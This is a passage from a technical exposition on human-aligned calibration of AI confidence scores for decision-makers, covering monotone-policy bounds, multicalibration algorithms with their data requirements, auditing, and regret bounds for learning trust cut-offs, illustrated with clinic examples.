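In the earlier notation this is α · (G₁ + 1.5 · G₀), where G₁ is what the right decision is worth for a patient who would benefit and G₀ what it is worth for one who would not. The theorem applies whether the model computes b from the recorded features alone or also takes h into account. Setting nothing aside, one can also put the MAE in place of α. (When Corvelo Benz and colleagues restate the bound in this form, the last utility reads u(0,1) instead of u(1,0). This must be a misprint, since the inequality can then fail.)

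Suppose that every right decision has utility +1 and every wrong one −1. Then G₁ = G₀ = 2, and the bound is 5α. With α = 0.05, some monotone policy has expected utility within 0.25 of the optimum, so it makes the right decision at most 12.5 percentage points less often than the optimal policy. The bound is uninformative once α reaches 0.2, where it equals 1. The best monotone policy can never lose more than 1, because treating everybody and treating nobody are both monotone policies, and the better of the two is right at least half the time.

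### Why the bound holds

The following argument proves a slightly stronger result than the theorem. It excludes some cases and raises the threshold slightly, from c to c + α/2. The doctor treats the patients in a cell if the true chance exceeds the raised threshold in that cell or in any cell where neither confidence value is higher. This policy is monotone because raising h or b can only add to the cells that would trigger treatment.

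If the policy leaves a cell untreated, the chance in that cell is at most c + α/2. If the policy treats a cell, that cell or one below it has a chance above c + α/2. By α-alignment, the treated cell's chance is at most α lower than that, so it is above c − α/2. So the doctor makes a mistake only when the true chance is within α/2 of the threshold c, where the decision matters little.

As before, treating a patient with chance p changes expected utility by (G₀ + G₁) · (p − c). A mistake about the remaining cases therefore costs at most (G₀ + G₁) · α/2 per patient. The policy may be quite wrong about the cases set aside, but they make up at most a fraction α/2 of all patients, and each costs at most the larger of G₀ and G₁. The total loss is at most

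(α/2) · [G₀ + G₁ + max(G₀, G₁)],

which is never more than the bound in Theorem 5.

For utilities of +1 and −1, this bound is 3α instead of 5α. It can't be lower than α. Suppose two equally large cells are in the wrong order, and one has a chance α/2 above the threshold while the other's is α/2 below it. The two-cell lemma from the proof of Theorem 3 then gives a loss of exactly α.

### How much misalignment costs in practice

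The bound covers the worst case, and the actual loss is often far smaller. Suppose that, in the table of 600 patients, treating someone who benefits has utility 3, treating someone who doesn't has utility −1, and leaving a patient untreated has utility 0. The threshold for treatment is then 25%. The optimal policy treats four of the six cells, for a total utility of 480. It leaves out the cell with low confidence and b = 0.20, where the chance of benefit is 10%, and the cell with high confidence and b = 0.30, where it is 20%.

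A monotone policy can't leave out the second of these without also leaving out the cells with chances of 40% and 30%. The best monotone policy treats it too and gains 460, so misalignment lowers this doctor's gain by 20. With the MAE of 0.20 as α, the theorem's bound on the loss is 0.2 · (3 + 1.5) = 0.9 per patient, or 540 in total, which is more than the maximum possible gain of 480.

A doctor with a 50% threshold loses nothing from the same misalignment, because the cells in the wrong order all have chances below 50%.

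The upper limit on the gap between monotone and optimal decisions is proportional to the MAE, although Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez wrote in 2025 that the gap itself is. A small MAE therefore guarantees a small gap, but a large MAE can do little harm if it comes from a tiny cell or from a reversal on one side of the threshold. This makes the MAE more useful for ruling out a large gap than for showing that one exists. In the card game, the best monotone guess was barely less accurate in the group with the worst alignment than in the others.

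### What the theorem leaves open

Theorem 5 guarantees that a good monotone policy exists, but not that the doctor will find it. The cut-offs depend on the true probabilities in the cells, and alignment puts these in order without revealing their values. A doctor can therefore do badly even with a perfectly aligned model, for example by averaging the two confidence values or trusting the model too much.

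The best monotone policy is never worse than thresholding b, because thresholding b is itself monotone. But it may be no better, so the theorem also doesn't guarantee that doctor and model together will beat the model alone. If h adds no information to b, the two policies perform equally well, and letting h change the decision can only do harm.

Human alignment also doesn't guarantee that the model is useful. If a model gives every patient the same confidence b, alignment requires only that positive outcomes do not become rarer as the doctor's own confidence rises. Any doctor whose confidence is informative meets that requirement, so the model is perfectly aligned with every such doctor even though it is useless to them.

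In the 30-patient clinic, a model that always reported 0.4 would be perfectly calibrated, since 12 of the 30 patients are ill, and also perfectly aligned. The best monotone policy would then do as well as the optimal one, but both would be right for only 20 patients. With the original, misaligned model, a monotone doctor could be right for 26. Perfect alignment closes the gap here by lowering the optimum, so a developer who chose between models by alignment error alone could pick the worse one.

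The guarantee is also worth more to some doctors than to others, because the theorem compares each doctor with the best policy for that doctor's own confidence values. That policy achieves less when the doctor's confidence carries little information. Gao et al. (2026), in *Fair Decision Utility in Human-AI Collaboration*, prove that neither calibration nor human-alignment is enough to give equal utility to groups of decision-makers whose confidence differs in accuracy. They add a condition across groups, called inter-group-alignment, and use both kinds of alignment to bound the difference in utility between groups.

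### Alignment and calibration are independent

A model can be calibrated without being aligned. In the table of 600 patients, the bottom row matches the stated confidence values exactly, but the MAE is 0.20. In the card game with real players, the group with the largest MAE, also 0.20, had a measured calibration error of 0.036, compared with 0.055 and 0.090 for the two better-aligned groups.

A model can also be aligned without being calibrated. Suppose that the true chances in four equally large cells are as follows.

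| Human confidence | Lower model confidence | Higher model confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 60% |
| High | 30% | 80% |

The chance of benefit rises along each row and down each column, so the model is perfectly aligned. It would be calibrated if it reported 0.20 for the patients in the first column and 0.70 for those in the second. If it reported 0.90 and 0.95 instead, it would greatly exaggerate the chance of benefit but still be perfectly aligned. Each cell would contain the same patients and the columns would be in the same order, so every comparison in the definition would have the same result.

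The same is true of any strictly increasing distortion of b, because alignment depends only on the order of the model's values and on which patients share a value. The MAE, the EAE and the best monotone policy's utility all stay the same. The model could even report grades from A to E instead of numbers.

The distortion must be strictly increasing because merging confidence values can break alignment. In this invented example, the model is perfectly aligned until someone rounds its two confidence values to the same number.

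| Human confidence | Lower b | Higher b | After rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 of 10 ill (10%) | 63 of 90 ill (70%) | 64 of 100 ill (64%) |
| High | 18 of 90 ill (20%) | 8 of 10 ill (80%) | 26 of 100 ill (26%) |

At each of the two values of the model's confidence b, patients are ill more often when the doctor's confidence is high. But most of the doctor's low-confidence patients have the higher b, so once the two values are merged, patients are ill more often when the doctor's confidence is low. Displaying the model's confidence to the nearest 10%, or only as "low" or "high", can cause the same reversal.

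### Human-aligned calibration

Alignment is enough for a near-optimal monotone policy to exist, but Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez also require calibration because they want the confidence values to be interpretable as well as useful. They define human-aligned calibration as requiring that the model be α-aligned with the decision-maker and that its confidence match actual frequencies within the same tolerance α.

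A doctor with a threshold of 50% who takes the uncalibrated model's reports of 0.90 and 0.95 at face value treats everybody, including the patients in the first column, only 20% of whom would benefit. With enough experience, the doctor might learn that 0.90 from this model is a reason not to treat. With a calibrated model, the doctor doesn't have to learn this, because comparing b with c is already the best policy that uses b alone. A doctor new to the model can start with that policy, and if the model is also aligned, they can later make full use of their own confidence without needing a non-monotone rule.

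Even when a model is perfectly aligned and calibrated, as the four-cell model is with values of 0.20 and 0.70, the doctor may still have to learn from outcomes when to treat. A doctor with a threshold of 25% has to learn this way that patients with b = 0.20 need treatment only when the doctor's own confidence is high.

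## Recalibrating the model for each level of human confidence

In the clinic with 30 patients, all the patients with a model confidence of 0.6 had the disease when the doctor's confidence was low, and none had it when the doctor's confidence was high. A developer with records of h, b and the outcome can correct this by recalibrating the model separately at each level of human confidence. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that this makes the model both calibrated and human-aligned. They borrowed the method, called multicalibration, from research on algorithmic fairness.

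### Calibration within groups

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) addresses models that are accurate for a group on average but unfair to people within it. The paper describes a community whose members are, on average, unlikely to repay a loan. A lender could assign every member the average repayment rate. These predictions would be calibrated for the community as a whole, but far too pessimistic about the members who could easily repay. Multicalibration therefore requires calibration within each of many specified groups, which may overlap. For example, a developer could specify every group defined by a combination of four recorded attributes.

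To align a model with a doctor, the developer defines the groups by the doctor's confidence. With three levels of h there are three groups: the cases where h is low, middle and high. Perfect multicalibration then means that

P(Y = 1 | h, b) = b  for every h and b.

The approximate version, α-multicalibration, applies the earlier calibration tolerance α within each group.

Theorem 8 of the 2023 paper states that a model with (α/2)-multicalibration over these groups satisfies human-aligned calibration with tolerance α. The proof is short. Take two cells, (h, b) and (h′, b′), with b ≤ b′. The true chance in the first is at most b + α/2, and the true chance in the second is at least b′ − α/2. So

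P(Y = 1 | h, b) − P(Y = 1 | h′, b′) ≤ b − b′ + α ≤ α,

which is the alignment condition. (The printed proof has a sign error in an intermediate line, but the result is correct.) Overall calibration follows because the cases with a given b are a mixture of cases from the different levels of h. If the share of positive outcomes is within α/2 of b in every part of the mixture, it is also within α/2 of b in the whole.

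The proof doesn't use the order of h and h′, so multicalibration is a stronger condition than alignment. It requires two cells with the same b to have nearly the same true chance, whatever the doctor thinks. For example, the aligned and calibrated four-cell model that reports 0.20 and 0.70 isn't multicalibrated, because it reports 0.20 both for patients with a 10% chance and for patients with a 30% chance. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez suspect that an algorithm designed only for alignment could need less data and computation.

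### The clinic after recalibration

In the 30-patient clinic, the developer replaces each value of b by the share of ill patients in its cell.

| Human confidence h | Original b | Patients | Patients with the disease | Recalibrated b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Treating only the patients whose recalibrated b is above 0.5 is right for all 30. This policy is monotone, and the best monotone policy with the original values was right for 26. The model is still not given the sign that the doctor sees, but h indicates whether the sign is present.

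Multicalibration alone would not have guaranteed this improvement. Suppose the model reported 0.3 whenever the doctor's confidence was 0.3, and 0.6 whenever it was 0.6. It would be perfectly multicalibrated, because those are the true rates at the two levels, but it would only repeat the doctor's confidence, and the doctor would be right for 20 patients. A useful recalibration has to keep the original model's distinctions.

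### Correcting the values step by step

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez describe two algorithms. One is the iterative method of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, which divides the scale from 0 to 1 into bins of fixed width λ and works as follows, with a tolerance α′:

1. Take a cell, such as the cases with high human confidence and b between 0.2 and 0.3. Skip it if it contains less than a fraction α′λ of the cases at that level of h.
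2. Compare the average b in the cell with the share of positive outcomes.
3. If they differ by more than α′, add the difference to b for every case in the cell, keeping the results between 0 and 1.
4. Repeat until no cell needs correcting. Then replace every b by the average b in its bin, taken over all levels of h.

The algorithm has to repeat because corrected cases can move into another bin. If the cases in the example have an average b of 0.25 but 45% of them turn out positive, the algorithm raises their values by 0.20. Many then join the cases already between 0.4 and 0.5, so the algorithm has to check that cell again. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) describes this repeated sorting into a finite set of values as a common obstacle to practical methods. The sorting is hard to avoid because calibration is a condition on cases that share a prediction, and each correction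 changes which cases share one.

Shifting the predictions in a cell by their average error d reduces the mean squared error in that cell by at least d². If the rarest level of h makes up a fraction γ of all cases, every correction reduces the overall squared error by more than α′³λγ. The error cannot start above 1, so the process ends after fewer than 1/(α′³λγ) corrections. For the same reason, recalibration loses little accuracy. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that one can multicalibrate any model to tolerance α while raising its mean squared error by less than 6α, and that large corrections improve accuracy.

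The final values satisfy multicalibration with tolerance α′ + λ. Theorem 8 requires a tolerance of α/2, so the developer can set both α′ and λ to α/4. Proposition 1 of the 2023 paper shows that the values are also aligned with tolerance 2α′ + λ. A developer who wants only alignment can therefore use a looser α′ of 3α/8. For α = 0.1, this allows errors of 0.0375 in a cell instead of 0.025.

To use the result on new patients, the developer also needs to save the corrections. According to *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All* (2024), the pseudocode of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues omits this step. The 2024 paper's implementation stores the corrections in a list and applies them in order to every new case.

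### A separate table for each level

The other algorithm, uniform-mass binning, needs no repetition. For each level of human confidence h, the developer sorts the records by b and cuts them into 1/λ bins with equal numbers of records. The new value for each bin is the share of positive outcomes in it. When a new patient arrives, the system uses h and the original b to find the bin and displays its value. With three levels of h and λ = 0.1, the correction is a table of 30 numbers.

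This works because the groups are disjoint. Each case has exactly one h, so correcting one level doesn't affect another. If the groups were women and people over 65, a 70-year-old woman would get two different corrected values. Okoroafor (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle*, notes that separate recalibration fails when groups overlap or are too numerous to list, which is typical in fairness applications. Neither problem arises with a few levels of human confidence. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez later used this algorithm for one group of players in their card game, and the largest alignment error fell by almost half.

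Recalibration also moves the task of learning about each of the 30 cells from the doctor to the developer, who can pool the records of many doctors.

### How much data this takes

Theorem 9 gives the number of records that uniform-mass binning needs to achieve human-aligned calibration with probability at least 1 − ξ. If there are k levels of human confidence and each makes up at least a fraction γ of cases, the number is of the order of

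k / (α²λγ) · log(k / (λξ)).

With three equally common levels, α = λ = 0.1, and ξ = 0.05, the first factor is 9,000 and the logarithm is about 6.4, so the formula gives roughly 58,000 records. Halving α would require four times as many.

This leaves out a constant, but the proof gives the full expressions, which require about 14,200 records at each level, or 43,000 in total if the developer can collect exactly that number for each. For a random sample, the requirement rises to about a million, mostly because the proof uses a very cautious bound on the risk that one level has too few records. A normal approximation suggests that about 48,000 would be enough, so the figure of 58,000 is realistic in size.

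The iterative algorithm has a much worse guarantee. Its formula is

log(k / (αγξ)) / (α^5.5 · γ^1.5),

which gives about 12 million for the same numbers, again without constants. That is for multicalibration with tolerance α, and the tolerance of α/2 in Theorem 8 would multiply it by about 50.

Later theory explains part of the difference. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that reaching an average error of ε takes about 1/ε³ records when the number of groups can grow as ε shrinks, compared with 1/ε² for ordinary calibration. With a fixed number of groups, 1/ε² is enough, but the method behind that result predicts one average for each combination of groups, which here would produce the useless model that repeats the doctor's opinion. The additional factor of 1/λ in Theorem 9 comes from keeping several bins at each level of h.

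These records are also harder to collect than ordinary calibration data, because each one needs the outcome and a confidence value that the person stated before seeing the model's. The existing data that Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez analysed in 2023 had 15,063 suitable predictions across four tasks. If accurate outcomes are the hardest part to obtain, weaker labels may help. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) tests whether such labels can replace a clean calibration set. In its simulations, the error in measuring multicalibration shrank in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of records, as theory predicts.

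### What is left for the doctor to do

A conventional risk model can score every patient on a ward overnight, but a recalibrated model cannot display anything until the doctor has entered their confidence, h. Two doctors who disagree about a patient may therefore see different numbers. Surprisingly, the number can also fall as the doctor's confidence rises. In the clinic, if the model's sign is present, the displayed value is 1 when the doctor's confidence is 0.3 and 0 when it is 0.6.

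If P(Y = 1 | h, b) = b, then the doctor's confidence h adds no information about Y once the model's confidence b is known. The optimal policy is to treat whenever b is above the threshold c, whatever the doctor thinks, because b already accounts for the doctor's confidence.

Unlike Theorem 5, this result specifies which policy to use: threshold b at c. With approximate multicalibration, this policy makes a mistake only when b and the true chance lie on opposite sides of c. If every cell's true chance is within α/2 of its displayed value, then in those cases it is also within α/2 of c. The policy therefore loses at most (G₀ + G₁) · α/2 per patient compared with the best policy that uses h and the recalibrated b. With utilities of +1 and −1 and α = 0.1, that means at most 10 percentage points fewer right decisions, and the doctor needs no practice to achieve this bound.

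The usual advice to weigh the model's opinion against one's own is wrong for a model recalibrated this way, because a doctor who keeps adjusting b toward their own opinion would count that opinion twice. In the earlier table of 600 patients, the treatment threshold was 25%, and the 100 patients with high human confidence and b = 0.30 had a 20% chance of benefit. After recalibration, the model displays 0.20 for these patients, so a doctor who applies the threshold to b does not treat them and reaches the optimal total utility of 480. If the doctor instead averages b with their own confidence, and that confidence is also calibrated so that "high" means 0.47, the average is about 0.33. The doctor then treats these patients, and the total drops to 460, which is what the best monotone policy achieved before recalibration.

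Software could ask the doctor for h and then make the decision, which is an odd result for a theory meant to help people who make the final decision themselves. The doctor's judgment still matters a great deal, because without h the model in the clinic supports only 20 right decisions instead of 30. But the doctor's role is to supply information, while the table of corrected values determines how the evidence is weighed.

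There are still reasons to leave the decision with the doctor. The threshold depends on what a missed disease or a needless treatment would mean for this patient, and the model has no information about that. The doctor may also know more than a confidence level can express. Because b is an average over all the cases with "high" confidence, it could be wrong for a case where that confidence rests on something unusual, just as the original b was wrong for particular levels of h. A developer could also aim for alignment without multicalibration, as in the four-cell model. The doctor would then have a real task in combining h and b, but would have to learn how to do it.

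Before collecting tens of thousands of confidence values, a hospital can test whether they would add anything. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (2024) describes a method that sorts cases into subsets within which no model from a given class can predict the outcome any better. It then checks whether the expert's predictions still vary with the outcome inside a subset. If they do, the expert has information that those models can't extract from the data. In the clinic, the ten patients with the model's sign form such a subset, and h separates the ill from the healthy perfectly, though in the wrong order.

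### When the correction is worth its cost

In *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) ran multicalibration algorithms more than 40,000 times on over 1,000 models for five tabular datasets, with groups defined by attributes such as race, sex and age. Well-calibrated models, such as simple neural networks and logistic regression, were usually close to multicalibrated too, and the algorithms rarely improved them. The algorithms helped poorly calibrated models, but isotonic regression, a standard method that fits a never-decreasing curve from predictions to outcomes, often helped nearly as much. In five of six experiments with larger image and language models, the iterative algorithm reduced the worst group's calibration error, for example from 0.07 to 0.02 for tissue images.

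The data used for correction also can't be used for training. On one tabular dataset, lowering the worst group's error in this way reduced accuracy by about 2%.

These findings are less discouraging for human alignment than they seem, because human confidence also reflects things that are not in the model's data. Hansen and colleagues mostly used groups defined by the recorded data, so a good model can often learn the differences between them during training. In the clinic, ordinary isotonic regression would leave the model's values of 0.3 and 0.6 unchanged, because they are already calibrated overall. Running it separately for each h would help only partly. Among the patients with h = 0.6, the healthy ones have the higher b, and since the fitted curve can't decrease, it would assign 0.6 to all ten. Thresholding the results would give the right decision for 26 patients.

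The strongest evidence that multicalibration can be practical comes from industry. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a method used in hundreds of models at Meta. The developer supplies a list of features instead of a list of groups. Decision trees use these features and the model's current prediction to learn where the prediction is too high or too low. The method repeats this with the corrected predictions until the error on held-out data stops falling, and it leaves the model unchanged if the first round doesn't help. In live comparisons, it did significantly better than Platt scaling, a simple standard correction, for 24 of 27 models. It also reduced calibration error for 86% of a separate set of more than 120 models. A developer could add h to the list of features, although the paper did not test this.

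### Checking the result

A hospital that buys a recalibrated model will want to verify it on its own cases, which can be hard. For some large collections of groups, Okoroafor shows that it takes less computation to learn a multicalibrated model than to measure the error of an existing one. *Auditability and the Landscape of Distance to Multicalibration* (Derhake, Devic and colleagues, 2026) shows that a small calibration error in the worst group doesn't guarantee that the model is close to a multicalibrated one. The distance to the nearest perfectly multicalibrated model measures that closeness directly, but no finite sample is always enough to estimate it, because a tiny change in the true probabilities can make it jump. The paper proposes a smoothed version of this distance that avoids both problems.

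With only a few levels of h, an auditor can examine each one in turn. *Measuring multi-calibration* (Guy, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) offers a method that needs no bins. Within each group, here the cases that share a level of h, the auditor sorts the cases by b and keeps a running total of outcomes minus predictions. For a calibrated model the total stays near zero, so the distance between its highest and lowest points measures the miscalibration. The auditor divides this distance by the standard deviation that chance alone would produce, so that small groups with noisy results don't dominate, and then reports the worst group.

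In the original clinic, the first six of the ten patients with h = 0.6 are ill and received 0.3, which raises the total to 4.2. The other four are healthy and received 0.6, which lowers it to 1.8. The total therefore has a range of 4.2, or about 2.8 standard deviations. For the 20 patients with h = 0.3, the range is also 4.2, or 2.0 standard deviations. A calibrated model's range would average at most about 1.6 standard deviations. Over all 30 patients, the errors cancel exactly at both values of b, so an auditor who had not recorded h would find nothing wrong.

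## Learning from experience when to rely on the model

A doctor whose model is recalibrated for each level of human confidence can compare b with the treatment threshold. If the model is only aligned, a good monotone policy exists, but the doctor still has to find it. Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2026) study how fast someone can find such a policy by deciding cases one at a time and seeing how each turns out. They show that alignment can make learning much faster when the model reports many different confidence values.

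### Regret and feedback

The doctor sees T patients in turn. For each patient, the doctor forms h, sees b, decides, and then learns Y. The patients are independent draws from one population, and the model doesn't change. At the start, the doctor knows nothing about the true chances in the cells.

Regret is the total expected utility that the doctor loses over the T patients compared with using the optimal policy from the start. Suppose a right decision is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. Failing to treat a patient with a 70% chance of benefit then adds 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 to the regret, whether or not that patient would have benefited. A doctor who never improves loses about the same amount on every patient, so regret grows in proportion to T. If regret grows only like √T, it is around 10 after 100 patients and 100 after 10,000, so the average loss per patient falls from 0.1 to 0.01. Hartline (2026),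 in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, describes an average loss that shrinks toward zero as a relaxed form of rationality that simple algorithms can achieve.

How fast people learn depends on what they find out after each decision. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) distinguishes full feedback, where the learner sees what every option would have earned, from bandit feedback, where the learner sees only the result of the chosen option. An investor who buys one stock can look up how the others did. A news site that shows a reader one headline doesn't find out whether the reader would have clicked on another.

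Corvelo Benz and colleagues assume full feedback, so the doctor learns Y whatever the decision was. One of their examples is antibiotic treatment, which doctors often start before a laboratory culture shows whether the bacteria are resistant. The doctor has no reason to experiment, because the decision doesn't affect what they learn.

### Learning each cell separately

Without alignment, the patients in one cell may reveal nothing about those in another. Write |H| for the number of levels of human confidence and |B| for the number of values that b can take. Theorem 1 of the 2026 paper states that for any method of learning there is a decision problem in which the expected regret is at least of the order of

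√(|H| · |B| · T).

The hard problems are those in which the true chance in every cell is close to the decision threshold. Suppose the threshold is 50% and each cell's true chance is, at random, either ½ + ε or ½ − ε. The doctor needs about 1/ε² patients in a cell to tell which it is. If the patients are spread evenly, each cell gets T/(|H|·|B|) of them, so an ε of about √(|H|·|B|/T) is just too small to detect reliably. The doctor then decides wrongly for a constant share of the patients and loses 2ε each time, so the total loss over T patients is on the order of √(|H|·|B|·T).

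Learning is even harder when the model reports probabilities to many decimal places, because almost every patient falls into a new cell. If b can take infinitely many values, learning is impossible without assumptions about the policy. Rounding b would reduce the number of cells but can break alignment.

### One cut-off for each level of confidence

Under perfect alignment, the true chance of benefit at each h can cross the treatment threshold only once as b rises, so the optimal policy needs just one cut-off b*(h) per level. With 4 levels of h and 100 values of b, there are 2⁴⁰⁰ deterministic policies, a number with 121 digits, but only about 104 million ways to choose four cut-offs. The doctor can also look for each cut-off separately.

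The learning algorithm does the following for every new patient:

1. Collect the earlier patients with the same h.
2. For each possible cut-off, calculate the average utility of treating exactly those earlier patients whose b was above it.
3. Choose the cut-off with the highest average, and treat the new patient if b is above it.
4. Observe the outcome and add the patient to the records.

The second step needs full feedback because it uses the outcomes of patients the doctor did not treat. Suppose that the doctor has seen seven earlier patients at one level of h and that the two kinds of error are equally bad.

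| Model confidence b | Would benefit from treatment | Right decisions out of 7 with the cut-off at this b |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | No | 4 |
| 0.2 | No | 5 |
| 0.3 | Yes | 4 |
| 0.4 | No | 5 |
| 0.5 | No | 6 |
| 0.7 | Yes | 5 |
| 0.9 | Yes | 4 |

The best cut-off is 0.5, so the doctor treats a new patient with b = 0.8, although no earlier patient had that value. The doctor doesn't treat a new patient with b = 0.3, although the one earlier patient with that value would have benefited. A doctor who learned about each cell separately would have no data for 0.8 and would treat at 0.3 because of a single case.

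The algorithm uses only the order of the b values, so the model doesn't have to be calibrated. The theorems don't account for the head start that calibration gives a doctor who is new to the model.

### The bounds under alignment

Theorem 4 states that, with perfect alignment, the algorithm's expected regret is at most of the order of

√(|H| · T · log T).

The number of model values, |B|, no longer appears in the formula. After n patients at one level of h, the estimated utility of a cut-off is typically off by about 1/√n. Losses that shrink at this rate add up to about 2√n over n patients. With T/|H| patients at each of |H| levels, the total is on the order of √(|H|·T), ignoring the logarithm.

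This argument requires the estimates for all cut-offs to be accurate at the same time. That follows from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which limits the largest gap between the distribution of a sample and that of the population, however many points one compares. With 200 patients, for example, there is at least a 95% chance that, for every value at once, the observed share of patients with b at or below that value is within 10 percentage points of the true share.

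Theorem 6 gives a smaller bound, √(T·log T), if √|H| is at most proportional to log T and the possible values of b are countable. The printed proof doesn't quite establish this because its last line still has a factor of √|H| inside the square root, which matters if √|H| grows as fast as log T. The bound does hold for a fixed number of levels, such as four, but Theorem 4 already gives a bound of the same order in that case.

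Some dependence on |H| is unavoidable. Suppose each level of h occurs with only one value of b, and b falls as h rises. The alignment condition doesn't compare any two of these cells, so the model is perfectly aligned whatever the true chances are, and the doctor has to learn about each level separately. Corvelo Benz and colleagues leave open whether a learner could do better by also using the fact that the optimal cut-off never has to rise with h, but this would not help in the example above.

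### How much faster

With |H| = 4, |B| = 100 and T = 1,000, the formula without alignment gives √400,000, or about 632. The formula with alignment gives √(4 · 1,000 · 6.9), or about 166. The difference is plausible because 1,000 patients provide an average of only two or three for each of the 400 cells, but 250 for each of the four cut-offs.

These figures leave out constants, so they don't predict actual regret. With the constants from the proof of Theorem 4 and utilities between 0 and 1, the bound for 1,000 patients is about 2,600, although the doctor cannot lose more than 1,000. The bound becomes informative only after about 8,800 patients.

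The ratio of the two formulas is √(|B|/log T), so the advantage depends on how finely the model reports its confidence. With 100 confidence values and 1,000 patients, the ratio is 3.8, but with 10 values it is 1.2.

### Simulations on existing data

Corvelo Benz and colleagues then ran learning algorithms on records from two earlier experiments. One was the card game, with about 2,000 rounds in each of four groups. The other was from *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues, 2021), in which people judged the period of a painting ("Art"), the city in a photograph ("Cities"), whether a post was sarcastic ("Sarcasm") or whether a person earned more than $50,000 ("Census"). Each of these four tasks had between 2,878 and 4,701 usable judgments. Human confidence had four levels, and at each level the model's confidence had between 5 and 13 values.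 A right decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1.

The simulation compared four learners:

- the new algorithm
- follow-the-leader, which uses the cut-off with the highest total utility so far
- online isotonic regression, which fits a never-decreasing curve from b to the outcome at each h and treats when the curve is above c
- a baseline that learns about each cell separately

Each learner went through all the records 100 times, in a different random order each time. In all four card-game groups and three of the four other tasks, the three learners that use monotonicity found the optimal policy and had lower regret than the baseline. None of these datasets was perfectly aligned, with maximum alignment errors ranging from 0.06 to 0.20.

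The three learners had similar regret, which Corvelo Benz and colleagues take as a sign that the benefit doesn't depend on the particular algorithm, but the three algorithms are closely related. Follow-the-leader ranks cut-offs by total utility and the new algorithm ranks them by average utility over the same cases, so they choose the same cut-off apart from ties. Isotonic regression also splits the past cases at a best cut-off. In the table of seven patients, its fitted curve is 0 for the first two, 1/3 for the next three and 1 for the last two, so a threshold of 50% selects only the last two for treatment, as the new algorithm does.

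The Census task was the exception, with a maximum alignment error of 0.673. The three learners need only a weaker condition than full alignment, which is that at each h, the true chance must not fall as b rises. This held approximately in the other datasets but not in Census.

The weaker condition does not restrict how one level of h compares with another. In the earlier rounding example, patients were ill more often when human confidence was low. The model in that example is badly misaligned, but a learner with a separate cut-off for each level can still learn to treat the low-confidence patients and not the others. A doctor who is monotone in the 2023 sense would never adopt this policy.

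When the weaker condition fails, a doctor who uses cut-offs cannot match the optimal policy, even with practice. In the earlier table of 600 patients, the best cut-offs yield 460 and the optimal policy yields 480. A doctor who uses cut-offs therefore adds at least 20 to the regret, on average, for every 600 patients, while one who learns each cell separately eventually stops adding to it. Corvelo Benz and colleagues show that the bound from Theorem 5 of the 2023 paper, with the maximum alignment error in place of α, limits this permanent loss. For the utilities in the simulation, however, the bound is uninformative when the error is as large as in Census.

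The paper concludes that a high degree of alignment speeds up learning. Its simulations show this only for a learner that assumes monotonicity, in settings where monotonicity roughly holds. The baseline does not use alignment, and neither would a person who treated every combination of h and b as a separate problem.

### Would people learn this way?

Corvelo Benz and colleagues present the algorithm as a way to study how hard the learning problem is, not as a replacement for the decision-maker. Unlike a person, it keeps a complete record of past cases and compares every cut-off at each step. The simulated learners also pooled thousands of judgments from many people, while a single card player had 24 rounds, or about six for each level of confidence. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez had suggested in 2025 that players might learn when to trust themselves if they played more games, but they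 did not test this. The people in the other dataset could not have learned from outcomes, because Vodrahalli and colleagues gave them no feedback on individual questions.

There is some evidence that people learn simpler things about a model when they see outcomes. In three studies for which Berger and colleagues had data on every trial, participants came to follow the model more when it was the better performer, but only if they received informative signals. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports initial evidence that people who see the correct answers adjust their reliance on a language model's advice within a few rounds, but notes that such feedback may be rare or delayed in ordinary use, since people mostly ask about things they don't know. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants saw a model's recommendations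 about whether someone in an image was over 21. They received no explicit feedback and, as a group, showed no learning.

Judging how good a model is overall is easier than finding a separate cut-off for each level of one's own confidence. No experiment described here shows people learning these separate cut-offs. *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (Noti, Donahue and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the person eventually learns, and examines which information an algorithm should show them in the meantime.

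### When outcomes depend on the decision

Full feedback is often unrealistic in the examples that motivate the theory. A bank doesn't find out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid the loan, and a doctor may never know whether an untreated patient would have benefited from treatment. The 2026 paper's upper bounds don't cover such cases.

The algorithm can then get stuck on a cut-off that is too high. Suppose the first few patients with b = 0.4 happen not to benefit, although most such patients would. The doctor raises the cut-off, stops treating patients with b = 0.4 and never sees the evidence that would correct the mistake. To avoid this, the doctor would sometimes have to treat a patient against the doctor's own current best guess, which is hard to justify in medicine.

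*Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) studies this kind of partial feedback. The name comes from a learner who must taste or discard each apple and never finds out whether a discarded one was good. If both errors are equally bad, the best achievable regret over T rounds is between the order of √(L·T) and √(L·T·log T). L, the Littlestone dimension of a given set of rules, is the most mistakes an opponent can force on the best deterministic learner who sees every outcome and knows that some rule in the set is always right.

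This result applies to cut-offs. With 100 values of b, there are 101 possible cut-offs at each h, and a learner who halves the remaining options after every mistake makes at most 6 mistakes. Four levels of h therefore give L = 24. For 1,000 patients, the upper formula gives about 407, ignoring constants. This is between the 166 for full feedback with alignment and the 632 without alignment. So alignment should still help when outcomes appear only after a "yes", at least with equal costs and a limited number of model values.

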